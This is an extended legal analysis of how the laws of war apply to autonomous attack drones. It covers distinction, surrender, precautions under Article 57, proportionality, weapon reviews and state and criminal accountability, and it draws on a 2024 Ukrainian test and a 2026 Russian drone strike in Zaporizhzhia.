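The answer depends on whether the attack is the launch of ten drones at a trench line or each drone's dive. If the launch is the attack, the unconscious man is a casualty of a lawful attack. If each dive is an attack, each dive needs a lawful target. The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which fits either view, but the second is more convincing for a weapon that searches for individual people. An army that points a camera at a soldier from a few metres away can hardly argue that the circumstances gave it no chance to recognise his condition, because the army itself decided that nobody would look.

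But this argument would make the drone unlawful in a trench where the army could lawfully drop a large bomb, even if the bomb killed more of the wounded. Anyone who thinks the law should reduce suffering will find that hard to accept. This is a weakness in the case against the test, and it may be why some lawyers prefer to treat such drones like any other munition.

Surrender poses a similar problem. An autonomous quadcopter looks like a piloted one, so a soldier who sees it coming may drop his rifle and raise his hands. He has clearly expressed an intention to surrender, but nobody is there to accept it. The Geneva-based security centre DCAF points out that killing a combatant who has laid down his arms and surrendered is a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court. A prosecutor would still have to show what the accused knew and intended.

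Article 40 would apply if the unit had planned for nobody to survive. Niles quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead". This is weak evidence of an unlawful order, though it sounds damaging, because Kokhanovskyy did not command the unit and was describing the drone's capabilities to journalists. A gunner might describe a heavy bombardment in the same way. It would be much more serious if the commander had launched the drones knowing that soldiers there were trying to surrender.

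The ICRC considers that autonomous weapons designed to target people directly pose unacceptable risks to civilians and to combatants who are wounded or surrendering. It contrasts them with the anti-missile systems on warships, which generally operate in controlled settings against clearly defined military objects rather than people.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes two common objections to autonomous weapons. Critics doubt that machines can read the subtle cues that separate fighters from protected people, and they worry that the machines may be unpredictable. The first objection applies fully to the 2024 test. The second applies less, because a drone that attacks everything is fairly predictable, and a commander knows it will attack anyone it finds. Software that tries to spare some people is harder to predict, since its mistakes depend on lighting, clothing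 and posture.

### What a camera can and cannot establish

An image detector compares shapes in the camera picture with patterns it has learnt from thousands of labelled images, and gives each shape a label and a score. A simple autonomous drone might attack whenever the label is on its target list and the score is high enough. What it attacks therefore depends largely on which labels the makers used.

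Some military research uses very broad target categories. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested ready-made software on military footage with only two labels, "person" and "vehicle". The "vehicle" label covered cars, buses, tanks and military trucks so that the researchers could evaluate software trained on civilian pictures. This simplification was sensible for a study, but a drone that used the same labels would treat a bus and a tank alike.

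Narrower labels do not necessarily solve the problem. *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) used KIIT-MiTA, a set of drone images with seven military labels, including "soldier" and "tank". Software trained only on these images has no examples labelled "civilian", so it can classify a farmer as a soldier or ignore him, but it cannot classify him as a civilian. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same image set does not cover the variety of real conditions, and also uses thermal and night-time images. Thermal cameras detect people well in the dark, but they show heat, so a uniform and a civilian coat can look much the same.

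Military equipment is easier to identify because few civilian objects look like a tank. But image classifiers may do well in tests on vehicles because the pictures are unrealistically good. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of how these classifiers fail in real conditions, used a public collection of mostly sharp, well-centred images covering 18 classes of military vehicle. Its Ukrainian images came from only three publicly available videos, a small sample of a front where vehicles may be burnt out, muddy or half hidden under netting.

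Even a clear picture may not show whether a person is a lawful target. A uniform is good evidence that someone is a soldier, but it does not show whether he is a medic or whether he can still fight. Civilians sometimes wear camouflage jackets. Under Article 44, a fighter keeps his combatant status in situations where he cannot distinguish himself from civilians, as long as he carries his weapons openly. A man lying still behind a wall is a lawful target if he is taking cover but not if he is unconscious, and the picture may be identical in both cases. Watching him for several minutes might help, but a drone with a nearly empty battery cannot wait long.

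A video of an attack in Kherson, posted online on 4 August 2026, shows how much distinguishing civilians from military targets depends on context. A Russian first-person-view drone pursued a 52-year-old market vendor, who tried to prove he was a civilian by showing the pilot the vegetables he was selling. The drone exploded near him, and he survived. Krikunenko (2026) adds in *Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack* that Russian channels later alleged, without evidence, that his vehicle carried goods with a military use. A picture of the man could not have settled that allegation. Krikunenko also cautions that the presence of a camera on a drone does not by itself prove that an attack on a civilian was deliberate, because investigators must find out what the pilot could see and what else was nearby.

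If the pilot understood and attacked anyway, human control did not protect the vendor. Still, most people would understand why a man was holding up vegetables, while a detector would need to have been trained to recognise the gesture. Larger AI models that can interpret a whole scene might well interpret it correctly too, but they need much more computing power than a small quadcopter could carry in 2024, and a drone without a link cannot send its pictures to a bigger computer.

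Research on drones that obey hand signals gives a rough idea of how hard it would be for a drone to recognise surrender. In *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026), a gesture classifier for a small indoor drone was right 99.7 percent of the time in the easiest test, and 91.0 and 78.3 percent of the time in two stricter tests. With the drone hovering, the study's two classifiers were right 85.0 and 65.1 percent of the time. The people in the study were indoors, making agreed signals that they wanted the drone to understand, whereas a soldier surrendering in a smoky wood might wave a shirt, or raise only one arm because the other is broken.

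A 2021 gesture-recognition system for rescue drones used outdoor-style aerial video of ten gestures, but only six people performed them. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) uses that work as a test case for spotting errors in research methods. Six people are too few to show how well such software would recognize gestures made by other people, let alone by the wounded.

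Even a drone that could recognise a surrender could not take a prisoner, so it would have to leave, wait for troops to arrive, or come down harmlessly. Soldiers might learn to raise their hands until it had gone and then return to fighting. Article 37 prohibits feigning surrender in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy, but soldiers may break that rule, and an army that expects false surrenders will be tempted to leave out the recognition software.

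### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers and does not describe the 2024 test or any real drone. A line of trenches holds 100 people. Ninety-seven are soldiers who are still fighting, and three are people whom nobody may attack, such as two unconscious soldiers and a civilian who has come back for his dog.

Ten drones arrive, and each attacks one person at random. A single strike has a 97 percent chance of hitting a fighter. To find the chance that all ten strikes hit fighters, multiply 0.97 by itself ten times, which gives about 0.74. The chance of hitting at least one protected person is the remainder:

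1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26, or about 26 percent.

Now the makers add a filter. When a drone comes across a fighter, it attacks 95 percent of the time. When it comes across a protected person, it attacks 10 percent of the time. Otherwise it flies on until it finds somebody it will attack. If such a drone looked once at each of the 100 people, it would on average choose to attack 97 × 0.95 = 92.15 fighters and 3 × 0.10 = 0.3 protected people. Protected people therefore make up 0.3 ÷ 92.45, or about 0.32 percent, of its targets. For ten strikes:

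1 − 0.9968¹⁰ ≈ 0.03, or about 3 percent.

The filter looks like a great success. But suppose that the army sends the same drones to a village with 50 fighters and 50 protected people. The drone would now choose 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 fighters and 50 × 0.10 = 5 protected people. The protected share of its targets rises to 5 ÷ 52.5, or about 9.5 percent:

1 − 0.905¹⁰ ≈ 0.63, or about 63 percent.

The software works as well as it did in the trenches, but there are many more protected people for it to mistake for fighters. On average, about one of the ten strikes will hit a protected person. A maker's accuracy figures are therefore of little use to a commander who does not know who is in the area.

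The risk also depends on how the drones are designed. If each drone assessed only one person in the village and came down harmlessly when the filter rejected that person, the risk would fall to about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40), but many drones would attack nobody. The calculation assumes that the ten strikes are independent, which is doubtful for ten drones with the same software. If the software mistakes men on stretchers for crouching riflemen, all ten drones may make that mistake. Shared errors can make it more likely that no drone makes a mistake, but when something goes wrong, several people may die instead of one.

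Neither Protocol I nor the customary list gives a permitted error rate, so the percentage of risk alone, whether 3 or 26, does not determine whether an attack is lawful. A soldier who knowingly shoots one civilian has broken the law, even after a thousand lawful shots, while one who takes proper care and honestly mistakes a civilian for a fighter has not deliberately attacked a civilian.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of how large language models choose military targets, uses a stricter standard. It treats choosing purely civilian targets at any rate above zero as a conflict with Article 48, while recognising that the legal duties bind people, not models. A limit of zero makes sense for these choices because no army may decide to attack a purely civilian target, but it would be impossible to meet for recognition errors, which every weapon and soldier sometimes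 makes.

Still, a commander who knows that about one strike in ten will hit a protected person can expect such hits, which makes it harder to call them mistakes. In the village, that knowledge would make it very hard to argue that the army was distinguishing at all. In the trenches, the 3 percent risk would be easier to defend, though the commander would also have to satisfy the rules on precautions and, where civilians were at risk, proportionality.

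### The facts that would decide it

If the unit knew that the area held only Russian troops, the test probably respected the distinction between soldiers and civilians, however crude the software was. The wounded are a more serious problem, and Kokhanovskyy's account offers no answer to it. The missing facts are fairly specific:

- Whether the unit had watched the area, how long before the launch, and whether any civilians still lived there or passed through.
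- Where the drones could go. A fixed boundary and a short time limit would support the claim that the unit attacked a specific military position. Without them, the drones might have drifted towards an inhabited street.
- Which labels the software used. If it attacked only recognisable military vehicles, most of the argument about people falls away.
- Whether it could recognise raised hands, motionless bodies or a red cross, and what it did when the picture was unclear.
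- What the commander ordered, including any plan for soldiers who wanted to surrender.
- Who the dead soldiers were and what they were doing when the drones hit them. If they were already unconscious or giving themselves up, Article 41 becomes the central issue.

Surveillance footage from before the launch, the unit's orders and a copy of the software would resolve most of these questions. Ukraine probably has these records if they still exist, but it has published none of them.

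## What precautions must people take before they launch an autonomous drone?

Article 57 of Protocol I governs what people do before and during an attack. A unit can violate the article by launching drones without checking the area, even if the drones find only enemy soldiers. If the unit checks carefully and still kills a civilian, it may have complied.

The article starts with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including the movement of troops and equipment. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, cites two lawyers who conclude that an autonomous aircraft should therefore be able to avoid civilian air traffic, and should not crash into civilian buildings when its link fails. For attacks, the duties are more specific:

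- Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that nothing else in the protocol forbids attacking it.
- Take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians.
- Do not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive.
- Call off or suspend an attack once it is clear that the target is not military or that civilians would suffer excessive harm.
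- Warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit it.
- If several targets offer a similar military advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least.

### Who must act, and what is feasible?

Protocol I does not define "feasible". The usual definition comes from the CCW's protocols on mines and incendiary weapons, and covers whatever is "practicable or practically possible" given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) applies this definition to precautions generally. A platoon with one small surveillance drone does not have to know what an air force with satellites could find out, but it has to use the drone unless it has a good reason not to, such as a serious risk of giving away the attack.

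Several governments worried about the phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" when diplomats negotiated the protocol. Switzerland thought it might burden junior soldiers with responsibilities that belonged to senior officers, and intended to apply the duties only to high commands. Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden shared the concern. However, according to a 1987 commentary that Jensen quotes, a very large majority wanted one rule that also covered close combat, where junior officers may have to make such decisions. A speaker at a round table in Sanremo similarly argued that the duties bind anyone with the authority and practical ability to carry them out (International Institute of Humanitarian Law [IIHL], 2021). On this view, a sergeant who decides to launch ten drones has the same duties as a general who orders a bombardment, within the limits of what a sergeant can find out.

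Autonomous drones involve more people in the decision to attack. A commander picks the area, an operator enters its boundary into the system, and an engineer may have decided months earlier what the software treats as a target. Jensen would spread responsibility widely, from senior commanders to the people who develop, produce and review the weapon. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2021) also describes a narrower view, that one commander must make the legal judgments because commanders are best placed to assess the context. An engineer can hardly be said to plan an attack that nobody has thought of yet, but the commander cannot judge the attack without knowing what the engineer did. The ICRC expects users to understand the weapon's sensors and its definition of a target, and to know how bad weather, jamming or deception might affect it.

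Supporters of autonomy point out that modern armies often attack things that the person firing has not seen. Jensen cites the researcher Merel Ekelhof's example of an F-16 pilot who bombs a position in poor visibility, relying on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system without personally verifying anything. But a targeting team that included a lawyer had already reviewed that position, whereas nobody reviews the particular people or vehicles that an autonomous drone will attack.

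Article 82 of the protocol requires armies to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. A small drone team near Bakhmut is unlikely to have an adviser with it, so it would depend largely on standing instructions. The ICRC does not consider advance instructions sufficient on their own.

### Verification moves to the launch

People who launch an autonomous drone with no link to an operator make their last check before launch, whereas a pilot with live video can check a target almost until impact. According to the ICRC, commanders must assess every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, and allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike.

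A commander could not foresee everything a drone might encounter if it could roam freely for hours. Limits on area, duration and target type reduce what the commander has to foresee. Suppose civilian cars drive through an area at random times, once an hour on average. The chance of at least one car arriving during a search is 1 − e⁻ⁿ, where n is the average number expected in that time. During a six-minute search, n is 0.1 and the chance is about 10 percent. During an hour's search, n is 1 and the chance is about 63 percent. Expanding the area to include a second, equally busy road would double n.

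Governments disagree about whether checking an area counts as verifying a target. SIPRI reports that some states presume that any person or object inside a defined area of heavy fighting, sometimes called a "kill box", is a legitimate target. Other states and civil society groups doubt that location can show whether a target is legitimate. Even if watching a trench line has ruled out civilians, it cannot establish who will be unconscious when the drones arrive. Attackers must also do what is feasible to verify that the people they target are not unconscious.

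Lawyers disagree about whether a drone could do some of the checking itself. They have argued about taking people "out of the loop" since November 2012, when Human Rights Watch published a report that Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the Loop* calls a "scathing critique" of autonomous weapons. Jensen argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to do it, and that machines may one day do it as well as people or better. The ICRC says people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. SIPRI (2023) found that states seem to agree that people may use autonomous functions to support and even implement parts of these judgments, within limits.

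If the 2024 drones really attacked everything they saw, they did no checking that could have spared anyone, so the people who launched them had to do all the verification beforehand.

### Choosing the weapon

An attacker cannot excuse skipping a precaution by saying that an autonomous drone does not allow it. In the ICRC's view, the test is whether the precaution would have been feasible with another weapon. If a piloted drone could carry out the attack and would let a person break it off when a child appears, the attacker may have to use the piloted drone. An attacker choosing between two autonomous weapons may have to use the one that people can deactivate quickly.

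This argument could count against the unit that carried out the 2024 test. It sent piloted drones to the area afterwards, so it was evidently possible to control a drone there by then, perhaps because the jamming had eased or because the inspection drones flew higher or used other frequencies. Tom's Hardware mentions an academic who concluded that the test must have shown that keeping humans in the loop is militarily more effective. If so, the unit had little military reason to prefer autonomous drones, apart from wanting to try them out. But this duty concerns harm to civilians, so if there were none in the area, Article 57 allowed the unit to use either kind of drone.

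The duty to take precautions can also be a reason to use autonomous weapons. Paul Ney, then the US Defense Department's general counsel, argued in 2019 that autonomous functions make weapons more accurate and that operating a weapon by hand has no value in itself. If an army would otherwise shell the edge of a village for an hour, a few small drones may well be the more careful choice, provided they recognise their targets reliably.

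### Can anyone calculate proportionality?

Under the proportionality rule, commanders must weigh the civilian harm they can reasonably foresee, including damage to property, against the concrete and direct military advantage they can reasonably expect. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what they could foresee before launching it, even if it harms more or fewer civilians than expected. Foreseeable indirect harm also counts, such as harm to patients in a hospital that loses its power supply.

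The rule requires weighing civilian lives against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. The military value of a target also changes with the situation. For example, an army truck carrying ammunition to a battle has much more value than one that has broken down. SIPRI reports that many states and experts therefore think an algorithm cannot make the comparison.

Machine learning does not obviously solve this. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who points out that a learning system needs precisely labelled examples. To learn proportionality, it would need a large set of past attacks, each labelled proportionate or disproportionate. But the law may be deliberately vague so that commanders can use their judgment and defend it later, in which case such labels can hardly exist. The legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki is more optimistic. He argues that the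 usual standard, what a reasonable military commander would decide, is not inherently tied to human commanders and could be adapted for machines.

An army can use an autonomous drone without settling the argument over proportionality assessments by machines, because the commander can make the assessment before launch. Even those who reject assessments by machines accept that users can make them before an attack. The assessment is easy if no civilians or civilian property are nearby, because there is no civilian harm to weigh.

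The ICRC insists that every strike a drone might make must comply with the laws of war, so the commander has to consider the worst one. Suppose a drone could attack either a tank in an open field or a supply truck parked beside an occupied house. The strike on the tank would be easy to justify, but the strike on the truck might kill a family for the sake of one vehicle. A commander who cannot rule out the strike on the truck has to shrink the drone's operating area, take trucks off its target list or cancel the launch.

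When a commander launches a group of drones, it also matters whether their strikes count as one attack. Several countries, including Britain, France and Germany, assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts that several strikes can be judged as part of a larger operation if they belong together, for example if drones destroy radars to clear the way for an assault on an air-defence system. Otherwise the commander must justify each strike separately. No published account explains what larger operation, if any, the ten drones in the 2024 test were supporting.

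### Does the duty to cancel require a link?

Lawyers disagree about whether launching a drone that nobody can call off breaks the duty to cancel an attack when the facts change.

Part of the disagreement is about when the attack begins. The CCW's rules on mines apply from the moment someone lays the mine, and SIPRI suggests that the nearest equivalent to laying a mine is probably activating an autonomous weapon. SIPRI allows for an exception if the weapon starts searching only after it reaches its area, as Kokhanovskyy said the quadcopters did. The United States has argued that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack. The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack that begins at activation, when the system no longer needs a person to select and attack targets.

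In the 2024 test, the unit could not have suspended or cancelled the attack without a link, whether the attack began at launch or only at the front. If it began at launch, the unit had a duty to suspend it whenever it learned of a reason to do so. If it began only at the front, the unit had a further ten minutes in which it might have needed to cancel a planned attack.

Venezuela and a group of other states infer from the duty of constant care that people must supervise an autonomous weapon and be able to intervene. The ICRC also strongly prefers weapons that people can monitor and deactivate in time. If a weapon has no link that allows this, the ICRC accepts an effective mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose.

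Others reply that precautions depend on what is feasible, and that armies have always used weapons they could not call back. Artillery is one example, and nobody thinks that Article 57 outlawed it. Jensen quotes two defence analysts, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who trace the problem back to the first human who "hurled a rock in anger".

But the comparison with artillery is limited, because more can change during a drone's longer flight. A shell fired at a trench five kilometres away lands in well under a minute, at a point somebody chose. A car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers less than 700 metres in a minute, but almost seven kilometres during a ten-minute drone flight. A cruise missile may fly much longer, but it normally flies to a target people have already identified.

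Jensen also writes that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack based on evidence that either comes from outside or is "developed internally". The 2024 drones would probably fail this condition, because a drone without a link can rely only on its own evidence, and software that attacks everything cannot recognise a reason to stop, such as a civilian car. Jensen does not explain how this condition fits with the point about rocks, which cannot change course either. Still, Jensen requires more than Kokhanovskyy described, despite seeing no legal need for human judgment in targeting.

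The wording of the duty gives Ukraine a possible defence. Attackers must cancel only if a problem "becomes apparent", and perhaps no problem ever does if nobody can see what the drone is doing. Taken literally, this would reward armies for not looking. If a lookout saw a family drive into the area, the unit would have to cancel an attack that it could not cancel, while a more careless unit that never saw the family would have no such duty. The customary version of the rule requires only what is feasible, but the treaty's clause on cancelling does not contain the word "feasible".

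It makes more sense to judge precautions across the whole operation. If a unit has watched an isolated trench until the moment of launch, and can reasonably expect no civilian to reach it before the search ends, launching a drone without a link to its operator is much like firing artillery. The same launch into a village where people still live would be very hard to justify, because the unit could expect the situation to change and would have given up its ability to respond.

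Engineers can also give a drone a limited link instead of full video. A command to stop contains far less data than live video, so they can make it harder to jam, though not impossible. They can also design a drone to come down unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. This is safer for civilians, but an enemy could stop every such drone by jamming the signal, which defeats much of the purpose of autonomy.

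Article 57 requires warnings only for attacks that may affect civilians, so they are less of a problem on an empty stretch of front. Near a village, an army could not announce which house or road an autonomous drone would attack, because it would not know. It could still warn people to stay out of an area, much as armies fence off minefields. Civilians who stayed would still be legally protected from attack. The ICRC says an attacker may have to use a different weapon if that weapon would allow an effective warning and the autonomous one would not.

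### Reviewing a drone whose software changes

States must take some precautions long before an attack. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. According to SIPRI, this duty covers weapons bought off the shelf and those developed for further research and experimentation. Ukraine therefore had to conduct a review even though the 2024 launch was a test, but it is not known whether it did.

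The article gives no instructions for conducting reviews, and according to SIPRI, relatively few states were known to conduct them regularly as of 2021. Good practice is to start early, involve experts from several fields and test the weapon independently if possible.

Software updates make legal reviews harder. Gerald Mako points out in Small Wars Journal that military institutions usually set rules for a piece of equipment, buy it and maintain it, but a drone might receive an update a week later that greatly expands what it can do. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that participants at a UN consultation in January 2026 raised the same concern. Some also objected that the draft under discussion only recommended legal reviews and testing. Human Rights Watch stressed that Article 36 already makes reviews compulsory for many states.

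Few dispute that important changes require a new review. The ICRC demands one whenever a change affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets, and Jensen expects follow-up reviews for weapons that adapt or learn. Correcting the battery display would not require a new review, but adding "person" to a list of vehicles clearly would, because it turns an anti-vehicle weapon into one that targets people. Retraining the software on new pictures is a less obvious case. The list of targets stays the same, but the drone may become better at finding tanks in snow and start mistaking more ambulances for army trucks.

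To catch this, reviewers could run the old and new versions on the same recorded flights, using footage the makers had not trained on. They would need to count mistakes separately for ambulances, civilian cars, wounded soldiers and so on, because a good average can hide a serious weakness in one category. The footage should include darkness, smoke and snow if the army expects to fly in them. Reviewers would need a real drone to test whether it stays inside its boundary when someone jams or fakes its satellite navigation, whether it stops searching on time, and what it does when it is unsure.

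It takes many tests to show that a drone rarely makes mistakes. If a drone wrongly attacks a protected person in 1 percent of encounters, it still has about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 independent tests without a mistake. An army would therefore need about 300 encounters without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 percent. It would have to repeat the tests after every update that might change what the drone attacks. Recorded video makes this practical, but 300 clips of the same few volunteers would not be 300 independent tests.

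### A checklist for one launch

Suppose a unit wants to send ten autonomous quadcopters to a Russian trench line four kilometres away. The table lists what the unit should settle first and what is known about the same points in the 2024 test.

| Check | What a careful unit would do | The 2024 test |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Watch the trenches long enough to learn who uses them, and keep watching until launch | Unknown; Glavnoe mentions piloted drones only after the attack |
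| Target class | Limit the software to tanks and similar vehicles, or make sure that only enemy troops are present | "Everything it sees", as Niles quotes Kokhanovskyy; the software's actual target list is unknown |
| Boundary | Programme an area that the drones may not leave, with a margin for navigation errors | A designated section of the front; whether the software enforced a boundary is unknown |
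| Time limit | End the search before the last surveillance is out of date | About ten minutes of flight, according to dev.ua; the search time is unknown |
| Self-destruct or return | Make drones that find nothing return, or destroy or disarm themselves away from people | Unknown |
| Friendly and civilian movement | Keep the unit's own patrols out, inform neighbouring units, and watch or block the roads | Unknown |
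| Cancelling | Keep a way to stop the drones if feasible | Impossible once the drones had no link; possible earlier only if they started with one |

Besides watching the trenches, the unit has to know what is on the roads leading to them, or block those roads. If the drones fly for ten minutes and search for another five, a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can cover ten kilometres between the launch and the end of the search. Someone walking at five kilometres an hour would cover only about 1.25 kilometres. Launching from closer to the target would shorten both distances, but it would put the drone team in more danger.

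Boundaries need a similar margin. If jamming could put a drone 300 metres off course, a boundary 100 metres from the nearest house does not protect the people in that house.

People can make up for some uncertainty about the area by choosing which class of target the drone may attack. A tank is almost certainly military wherever the drone finds it. Trucks are much riskier. The ICRC warns that a weapon meant for the converted utility trucks soldiers use could easily attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. The truck destroyed in the 2024 test may have been an obvious army vehicle, but no published description makes that clear.

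Article 57 is meant to protect civilians, so commanders keep friendly troops away mainly out of self-interest. But a commander who would not let a patrol cross the area while the drone is searching evidently does not trust the software to tell people apart, and should not rely on it to spare civilians either.

To protect peaceful shipping, states agreed in 1907 that certain naval mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them. A similar rule for drones would have mattered in the 2024 test. Kokhanovskyy mentioned a couple of dead soldiers and one truck, which could account for about three of the ten drones. Unless several drones hit the same target or the inspection missed some of the damage, most of the ten crashed, missed or came down somewhere else. If those drones did not destroy or disarm themselves, their explosives may still have been there when people returned.

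## Who is answerable when an autonomous drone kills civilians?

Russia is answerable as a state for unlawful attacks by its drones, whether or not anyone identifies a guilty soldier. Convicting an individual is much harder, because a prosecutor has to show who launched the drone, what that person knew and intended, and often what the software did. The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026 is a better case for applying these rules than the 2024 test, because its victims were civilians and Ukrainian investigators have some of the hardware.

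### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On the evening of the strike, the Ukrainian news site Bigmir reported two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy. The death toll later rose to three. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

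The New York Times published the investigators' findings on 24 August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news outlet, identifies the drone as a Molniya, a small winged aircraft flying in a group of about six. The investigators believe an operator programs such a drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and its software picks the final target, such as a propane tank, as the drone gets close. On 6 July, the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded.

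The software's choice of target did not directly kill anybody, because the drone crashed before it reached the gas tanks at the petrol station. A drone with a clumsy pilot could also have crashed. If the autonomous drone had worked as intended, it would have blown up a gas tank in an inhabited city and might have killed more people.

The investigators examined wreckage from this drone and from other Molniyas that had struck Zaporizhzhia. The table sets out their main findings.

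| Finding | Why it suggests autonomy | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none in the group was transmitting | No operator could watch the video or steer | A person may have chosen the exact target before launch |
| The drones contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars | The drone could analyse camera pictures by itself | The same computer can also handle navigation |
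| The computer held pictures of the terrain | The drone could stay on course without a pilot | Finding the way is different from choosing a target |
| The code showed which kinds of object the software could recognise and attack | The drone could pick out a propane tank | Whether the fatal drone ran this code, and whether it had detected a tank before it crashed |

The code is the strongest evidence because it concerns targets as well as flight. Headlines have overstated what the Nvidia computer proves. In 2025 the technology site TechSpot described another Russian drone, the MS001, that carried the same computer, a Jetson Orin, along with a radio modem, so the computer's presence does not show that a drone flies without a radio link. The missing antennas are better evidence of that.

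### What remains unproven

The New York Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. According to Meduza, Ukrainian officials showed its reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, each containing an Nvidia module. Tu.no reports that the readable data also came from unexploded drones. The conclusion about the fatal drone therefore depends heavily on its resemblance to the others. This inference is reasonable if the drones were the same model and came in the same attack, but a defence lawyer would point out that an army testing new software may well load different versions onto different drones.

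All the named findings come from Ukrainian experts and officials, who have a stake in the result. Nvidia confirmed only that the photographs showed its product. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon is also debatable. According to the investigators, a person chose the petrol station and the software chose what to hit there. If the station was the target, the drone attacked something a person had selected, much like a missile that homes in on part of a building. If the drone would have dived at any propane tank it saw, including one in somebody's garden, it was selecting targets itself. The code might settle this, but Ukraine has not published it.

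Experts were less cautious. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system had killed civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Serhii Minaiev, who heads the air defence of Zaporizhzhia, said machines were now deciding to attack and called this a risk to the whole world. Bondar also said the Nvidia chips were the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with AI, which is a more modest claim than those in the headlines and one the chips support well.

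Meduza adds that Ukraine has been running its own tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests, but they raise the same question of who would answer for any that occurred.

### The state

Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. A state that violates the protocol must pay compensation if the case demands it. Under general international law, a soldier's conduct counts as the state's even if the soldier exceeded orders. If Ukraine could show that the launch team belonged to the Russian forces, it would not have to prove who launched the drone or that this person meant to kill anyone.

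Ukraine would still have to show that the attack broke a rule. Nobody has published evidence that the petrol station was a military objective. If it was an ordinary civilian station, sending the drone there violated the rule of distinction. If Russian planners had good reason to think that army vehicles refuelled there, Ukraine would have to rely on the rules on precautions and proportionality. If the unit took every feasible precaution and the drone crashed because of an unforeseeable fault, there might be no violation. By contrast, a 1972 treaty requires a state to pay for damage that its satellites and other space objects cause on the ground, even if it was not at fault.

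Russia is unlikely to pay voluntarily, and few courts could order it to. The European Court of Human Rights cannot hear complaints about anything Russia has done since 16 September 2022, when Russia stopped being bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2023 the Council of Europe, which the court is part of, set up a register where Ukrainians can record claims for harm Russia has done since the full-scale invasion. The families of the three dead can file a claim without naming a culprit, but registering it does not guarantee compensation.

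### The people who sent the drone

The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), lists several war crimes that might fit the strike. Two are intentionally directing an attack at civilians and intentionally directing one at civilian objects. A third is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

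Article 30 of the statute normally requires both intent and knowledge, so carelessness is not enough. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events".

The software makes little difference to who is answerable for the attack on the station. If an officer entered the station's coordinates knowing that it was an ordinary petrol station serving local drivers, that officer directed an attack at a civilian object. This is a crime even if the drone misses, and the officer could not blame the software, because the officer chose the target.

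The deaths are harder to punish as a separate crime. The officer may not have known that anyone was standing near the wall, and may have expected the drone to fly around the building. A prosecutor might be able to prove only recklessness, meaning that the officer knew of a serious risk to people and went ahead anyway.

Lawyers and judges have disagreed about whether recklessness is enough. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness when it convicted Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. In 2007 an ICC pre-trial chamber in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga accepted a standard close to recklessness, under which it was enough to foresee a result and accept it. Another ICC chamber rejected that standard in 2009, in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba. In 2014 the appeals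 judges in Lubanga's case required that the accused foresee the result as virtually certain.

Some lawyers still argue for the lower standard, because Article 30 applies only "unless otherwise provided" and customary law may provide otherwise. Their argument is weak for attacks on civilians, since the statute's definition of that crime contains the word "intentionally".

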